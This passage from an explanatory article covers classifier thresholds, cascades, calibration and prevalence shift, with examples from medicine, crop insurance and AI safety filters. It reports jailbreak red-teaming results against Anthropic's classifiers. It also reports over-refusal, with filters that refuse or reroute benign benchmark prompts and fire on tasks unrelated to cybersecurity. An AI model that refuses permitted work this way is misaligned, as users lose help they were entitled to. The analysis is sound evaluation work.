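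| False-alarm rate | Filter with a clear gap | Filter with overlapping bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 33% |

The area under the ROC curve averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but these filters differ mainly at the lowest false-alarm rates. Some researchers who work on rare dangers therefore ask for the detection rate at fixed, low false-alarm rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, and for ROC curves on logarithmic axes, which make differences at those low rates visible.

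To show with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. The calculation is the same as for caps on misses. Harmless cases are easy to collect, but they have to resemble what users really send.

### What one developer has published

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports figures for two generations of filters that screen conversations with its models for dangerous content. The first generation blocked 95% of the test attempts to get such content that the model's own training would not have stopped. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless queries. Anthropic had earlier described the rise in refusals as not statistically significant, so the true figure could be smaller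 or larger.

The second generation refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs. Anthropic did not publish a detection rate comparable to the earlier 95%, but reported that testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. That figure depends on how skilled the testers were and what they tried, so it does not establish 95% detection at a 0.05% false-alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second generation, reports that the new system was the most robust of the four compared. This suggests a better trade-off between detection and false alarms, not just a more permissive threshold.

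Part of the improvement came from giving the filter more information. The old system checked a user's messages and the model's replies separately, and the new one checks them together. In tests with people, this change alone more than halved the number of successful attempts, but it required 50% more computation. Anthropic offset the increase with a cascade. The first check uses very little computation and reuses calculations the language model has already made. It screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second check that uses more computation. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because it refuses nothing by itself.

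In a hypothetical cascade, the first check flags 5% of harmless conversations and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, so the overall false-alarm rate is 0.05%. The first check catches 99% of dangerous conversations and the second confirms 96% of those, so the cascade catches about 95%. The second check's 1% rate is harder to achieve than it seems, because the first check has already flagged every harmless conversation that reaches it as dangerous.

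A classifier can also perform far better in tests than in use. With the US National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying. Even if there were 900 prompts, only about 240 would have been benign, and zero false alarms in 240 is compatible with a true rate of 1.2%. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A later step that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

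### When people stop acting on alarms

A flagged case prevents harm only if somebody, or something, acts on it. Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. If a classifier detects a share $d$ of dangerous cases and people act properly on a share $r$ of the real alarms, the system stops only

$$d \times r$$

of the danger. Lowering the threshold raises $d$, but it may lower $r$ by more.

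Suppose one filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests in the million, with 10,000 false alarms, and a second catches 70%, with 100 false alarms. If reviewers act on every real alarm from the second filter, they stop 7 of the 10 dangerous requests. To do as well with the first, they would have to recognise at least 74% of its real alarms, and they would have to look through more than a thousand alarms for each real one. If they had time to review only 500 of those alarms, picked at random, they would see about half of one dangerous request on average. They could review the highest-scoring alarms first, but that amounts to raising the threshold again.

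The cost matrix in the decision rule usually leaves this out. It gives the five-hundredth false alarm of the day the same weight as the first, although later ones can also weaken the response to real danger. A designer can allow for this by capping the number of alarms, as with a hospital's limited supply of scans, or by measuring $r$ directly, for example by planting known dangerous cases among the alarms and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic came close to such a test by accident when its own testers, who didn't know that the nuclear classifier was running, sent deliberately worrying prompts and the classifier flagged them. This checked $d$ under realistic conditions, but it didn't test how a tired reviewer would respond to the flags.

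Engineers, like reviewers, can respond to false alarms by discounting every alarm. Uber designed its system to wait one second before emergency braking because some alarms would be false.

### Who gets the false alarms

A filter's average false-alarm rate can be tiny even when most of the false alarms affect a small group of users. If a filter refuses 0.05% of a million harmless requests, and all 500 refusals are among the 1% of requests that concern biology, then it refuses 5% of harmless biology requests. Anthropic's improved biology filter reduced false alarms mostly for people with everyday health questions. It still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so the company does not yet consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

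*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters refused test prompts or sent them to an older model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's comparison of two later models with identical weights, and attributes it to cybersecurity filters triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic still runs such filters on every request to its Fable models and says it is working to reduce false positives.

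A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a fallback instead of a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. This makes a lower threshold easier to justify, even though the confusion matrix stays the same. The fallback is still little help to someone whose work always triggers the filter.

False alarms can also be uneven when the classifier's probabilities are right. Suppose the bell curves describe two groups of people equally well, but 10% of one group and 1% of the other have a dangerous condition. A rule that flags everyone with a risk of at least 10% gives these results:

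| Prevalence in the group | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 58% | 1.4% |

Healthy people in the group where the condition is common are more than ten times as likely to get a false alarm as healthy people in the other group, where sick people are much more likely to be missed. Equal error rates would require a different risk threshold for each group, so two people with the same 10% risk would get different treatment. Someone therefore has to choose between equal error rates and equal treatment for people with the same risk.

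Predicted probabilities can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines APACHE IV, a score that predicts deaths among hospital patients, on the public part of the eICU dataset. Judged by the area under the ROC curve, the score worked noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The area under the curve measures only how well the score ranks patients, so a hospital that checked nothing else would have missed the miscalibration, which matters because a decision rule compares the probability with a fixed threshold. African Americans made up roughly 10% of the patients and about 10% of patients died, so, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge,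 the sample is too small to support a general conclusion about the score.

### When danger becomes rarer or more common

Prevalence also varies over time and between places. Suppose a model was trained on data in which 10% of cases were dangerous and is now used where 1% are. If the cases within each class look the same as before, the usual adjustment of the odds for the new prevalence lowers a predicted probability of 10% to about 1%.

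A designer who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would flag cases at a probability of 10%. Without the correction, the system now flags cases with a risk of 1%, as if a miss were 99 times as bad. For the bell curves, 1,000 cases at the new prevalence give:

| Decision rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at a stated 10% | 1.6 | 157 | 171 |
| Correct the probabilities, then flag at 10% | 5.8 | 14 | 66 |

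The correction lowers the total cost by more than 60% but more than triples the misses. An operator who watched only the miss rate would think the system had got worse. If the extra misses seem unacceptable, the designer's real cost ratio is probably higher than nine, and it's better to raise the ratio explicitly than to rely on an outdated base rate to limit misses.

The opposite change is more dangerous. When prevalence rises from 1% to 10%, a stated probability of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 55%, and the uncorrected rule dismisses every case below that risk. This could happen to a screening system at the start of an outbreak, when missing cases matters most.

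Flores and colleagues explain that the correction is valid when the condition produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms, and only the frequency of the condition varies. It doesn't suit forecasts in which the evidence comes before the outcome, because a change in the population then changes the mix of inputs but may leave the risk for each input unchanged. It also fails when the same condition starts to look different, such as when the images come from a new camera.

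### When the images get worse

Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) studied that last problem in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*. Smallholder farmers in Kenya photograph their maize with smartphones, and an insurer uses the pictures to decide on payouts. A farmer whose damaged crop is classified as healthy gets nothing, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary review. They argue that penalties built into a training loss don't reliably produce cautious behaviour once conditions change, and that the structure of the system should enforce caution instead.

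Its cascade has two networks. The first estimates the probability that a crop is damaged. If that probability is below 0.5, the system reports a healthy crop; otherwise, the second network classifies the damage as drought or weeds. During training, Hagbe and colleagues kept only versions of the first network that could recognise at least 95% of damaged crops in validation images. They compared the cascade with a single network that classifies images as healthy, drought or weeds, and tested both on 3,571 images, 2,616 of which showed damage.

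They then degraded the test images with either blur and colour changes or artificial sensor noise. The table gives the share of damaged crops that each system recognised as damaged, then the share of healthy crops that it recognised as healthy.

| System | Original images | Blur and colour changes | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.2% / 72.2% | 94.4% / 46.8% | 97.3% / 31.6% |
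| Single network, lower threshold | 96.5% / 62.2% | 98.7% / 28.9% | 99.5% / 15.0% |
| Cascade | 96.9% / 45.5% | 98.7% / 29.5% | 99.7% / 11.0% |

On the original images, the cascade missed about 149 fewer damaged crops than the single network and wrongly flagged 255 more healthy ones. That is a good exchange if a missed payout is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. But lowering the single network's threshold avoided about 139 misses for only 96 extra false alarms. The cascade's last ten or so avoided misses therefore cost about 160 false alarms. (Another of the paper's tests puts the cascade's recognition of damaged crops slightly higher, at 97.8%, which would make the exchange less lopsided.)

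Hagbe and colleagues reject the lower threshold as an alternative because it sends on 81% to 96% of images as possibly damaged, which removes most of the saving in work. The cascade also sends on most images, between 86% and 97%.

The results don't show that costs in a loss fail under changed conditions, because the single network had no costs in its loss and the study tested no network that did. The single network also recognised a larger share of damaged crops as the images got worse. All three systems called nearly everything damaged when the images were bad. Hagbe and colleagues describe this as a safe way for the cascade to fail. That is fair for missed damage, but under sensor noise the cascade recognised only one healthy crop in nine.

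The two-stage design did limit one kind of error. On drought, the cascade's F1 score stayed at 0.805 under both blur and noise, while the single network's fell from 0.787 to 0.654 with blur and 0.708 with noise. But only the cascade's first network received degraded images. The second always got clean copies, on the assumption that a server would process them properly. When Hagbe and colleagues added the sensor noise to both networks' images, the drought score fell from 0.893 to 0.569. (They report two different scores for the second network on clean images.) A comparable score for the single network under the same noise was 0.802. With blur on every image, the cascade did better than the single network, at 0.865 against 0.734. Separating the stages protects the diagnosis if an insurer can guarantee clean images for the second stage, but that insurer might also be able to clean the images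 for the first.

A false alarm in this cascade is also worse than an unnecessary review, because the second network can output only "drought" or "weeds" and so misdiagnoses every healthy crop that reaches it. In one test it misdiagnosed 526 of the 955 healthy crops, nine in ten of them as weeds. Only a person checking the results could correct these errors. The study covers one crop, two kinds of damage and eight counties, and pictures of the same field may appear in both the training and test sets, so the figures for new fields could be worse.

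### When the cost matrix is wrong

Even with accurate probabilities and stable conditions, a system makes poor decisions if its designer misjudges how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad, so the right threshold is 0.01, but the designer estimates the ratio at 9 and uses 0.10. The system then dismisses a case with a 5% risk. The expected loss is equivalent to 4.95 false alarms, compared with 0.95 if the case were flagged. An overconfident model with the right threshold would add the same loss of 4 if it put that risk below 1%. A calibration check could reveal that model's error but not the designer's, because the classifier's probabilities are right. The wrong threshold affects every case with a risk between 1% and 10% and no others.

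The reverse mistake often causes a smaller loss. If the true ratio is 9 and the designer assumes 99, the system flags the same case at an expected cost of 0.95 instead of dismissing it at 0.45, a loss of 0.5 units. It still isn't safe to exaggerate the cost of misses without limit, because a huge number of cases may have a risk just above 1%. Flagging a case with a 1% risk adds 0.9 units of expected cost if the true ratio is 9, whereas dismissing it adds none if the true ratio is 99.

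A designer who thinks a miss is equally likely to be as bad as 9 or 99 false alarms can average the two. The average is 54, which gives a threshold of 1/55, or 1.8%. That is well below 5.5%, the midpoint of the 10% and 1% thresholds that 9 and 99 give separately.

This calculation assumes that the cost of a false alarm is known and only the cost of a miss is uncertain. If instead the cost of a miss is fixed at 1 and a false alarm costs either 1/9 or 1/99, the average false alarm costs 0.061 and the threshold is 5.7%. The two cost ratios and their even odds are the same in both cases, but the thresholds differ by a factor of about three. Flores and colleagues make the general point that different ways of writing down the costs change what it means to be equally unsure about them. A designer therefore has to say which harm is uncertain. If a hospital knows quite precisely what a follow-up scan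 costs but has little idea what a late diagnosis costs, 1.8% is the better threshold.

### Scoring a classifier over a range of conditions

If the costs or the prevalence are uncertain, a test at a single threshold can favour the wrong classifier. Flores and colleagues propose averaging performance over the range of conditions a clinic might plausibly face. Their method builds on an old result about cross-entropy.

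Scale the costs so that a miss costs $1-t$ and a false alarm costs $t$, which makes $t$ the right threshold. A dangerous case with probability $p$ is a miss at every threshold above $p$. Adding up the cost of those misses, with equal weight for equal steps in the log odds of $t$, gives

$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,\frac{dt}{t(1-t)} = \int_p^1 \frac{dt}{t} = -\log p$$

That sum is the cross-entropy of the case. A harmless case is a false alarm at every threshold below $p$, and the same sum for it gives $-\log(1-p)$. So cross-entropy already measures the total loss from decisions over every possible threshold. Most of those thresholds are irrelevant, which weakens it as a test. For example, nobody screening for cancer would use a threshold of 0.9 or of one in a billion.

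The remedy is to restrict the sum to a range from $a$ to $b$. Write $\tilde p$ for the probability after raising it to $a$ if it is lower and cutting it to $b$ if it is higher. The loss becomes $\log(b/\tilde p)$ for a dangerous case and $\log\frac{1-a}{1-\tilde p}$ for a harmless one. With thresholds from 0.01 to 0.10, some examples are:

| Case | Stated probability | Cross-entropy | Restricted loss |
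|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.30 |
| Dangerous | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Dangerous | 0.03 | 3.51 | 1.20 |
| Dangerous | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.10 |

The restricted loss treats 0.001 and 0.01 alike because a doctor using any threshold in the range would dismiss both patients. It also treats 0.50 and 0.90 alike, since both lead to an alarm.

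Flores and colleagues apply the idea to prevalence, with the cost ratio held fixed. For each prevalence in the range, their score reweights the dangerous and harmless test cases, corrects the probabilities to match, and applies the cost-based threshold. Each dangerous case flagged earns one point, and each harmless case dismissed earns less, 1/99 of a point if the threshold is 0.01. Averaging over the prevalences gives a formula much like the restricted loss above, because a range of prevalences is equivalent to a range of thresholds on the original probabilities. For example, if 10% of test cases are dangerous and the threshold is 0.01, a clinic with a prevalence of 10% should flag patients whose uncorrected probability is at least 0.01, and a clinic with a prevalence of 1% should flag those at 0.10 or more. The model therefore needs good calibration only within the equivalent range of thresholds.

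The user supplies only the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, which is easier than describing a full probability distribution. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in log odds, so for a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls below one in 1,000. Because the score is an average over individual cases, a tester can estimate its uncertainty by resampling them. The score also has a meaningful unit, the value of catching one dangerous case.

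The area under the ROC curve is also an average over prevalences, as Flores and colleagues prove for calibrated models. But the weight on each prevalence depends on the model's scores, so two models tested on the same patients can be averaged with different weights. The area also ignores calibration, so APACHE IV could have a higher area for African American patients even though its probabilities for them were less well calibrated.

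A classifier can perform well on average over a range and still fail at one end of it, so a clinic that expects an outbreak should look at the high-prevalence results separately. The method also assumes a fixed cost ratio. Flores and colleagues extended it to uncertain costs, but they describe the resulting formulas as opaque and slow to compute. A simpler check is to recalculate each classifier's total cost at several plausible ratios. If the same classifier has the lowest total cost at all of them, as Model B does against Model A, the designer doesn't need a precise ratio. If the ranking reverses, as it does for the thresholds of 0.500 and 0.280, the designer has to find out whether the true ratio is above or below the point where it reverses.
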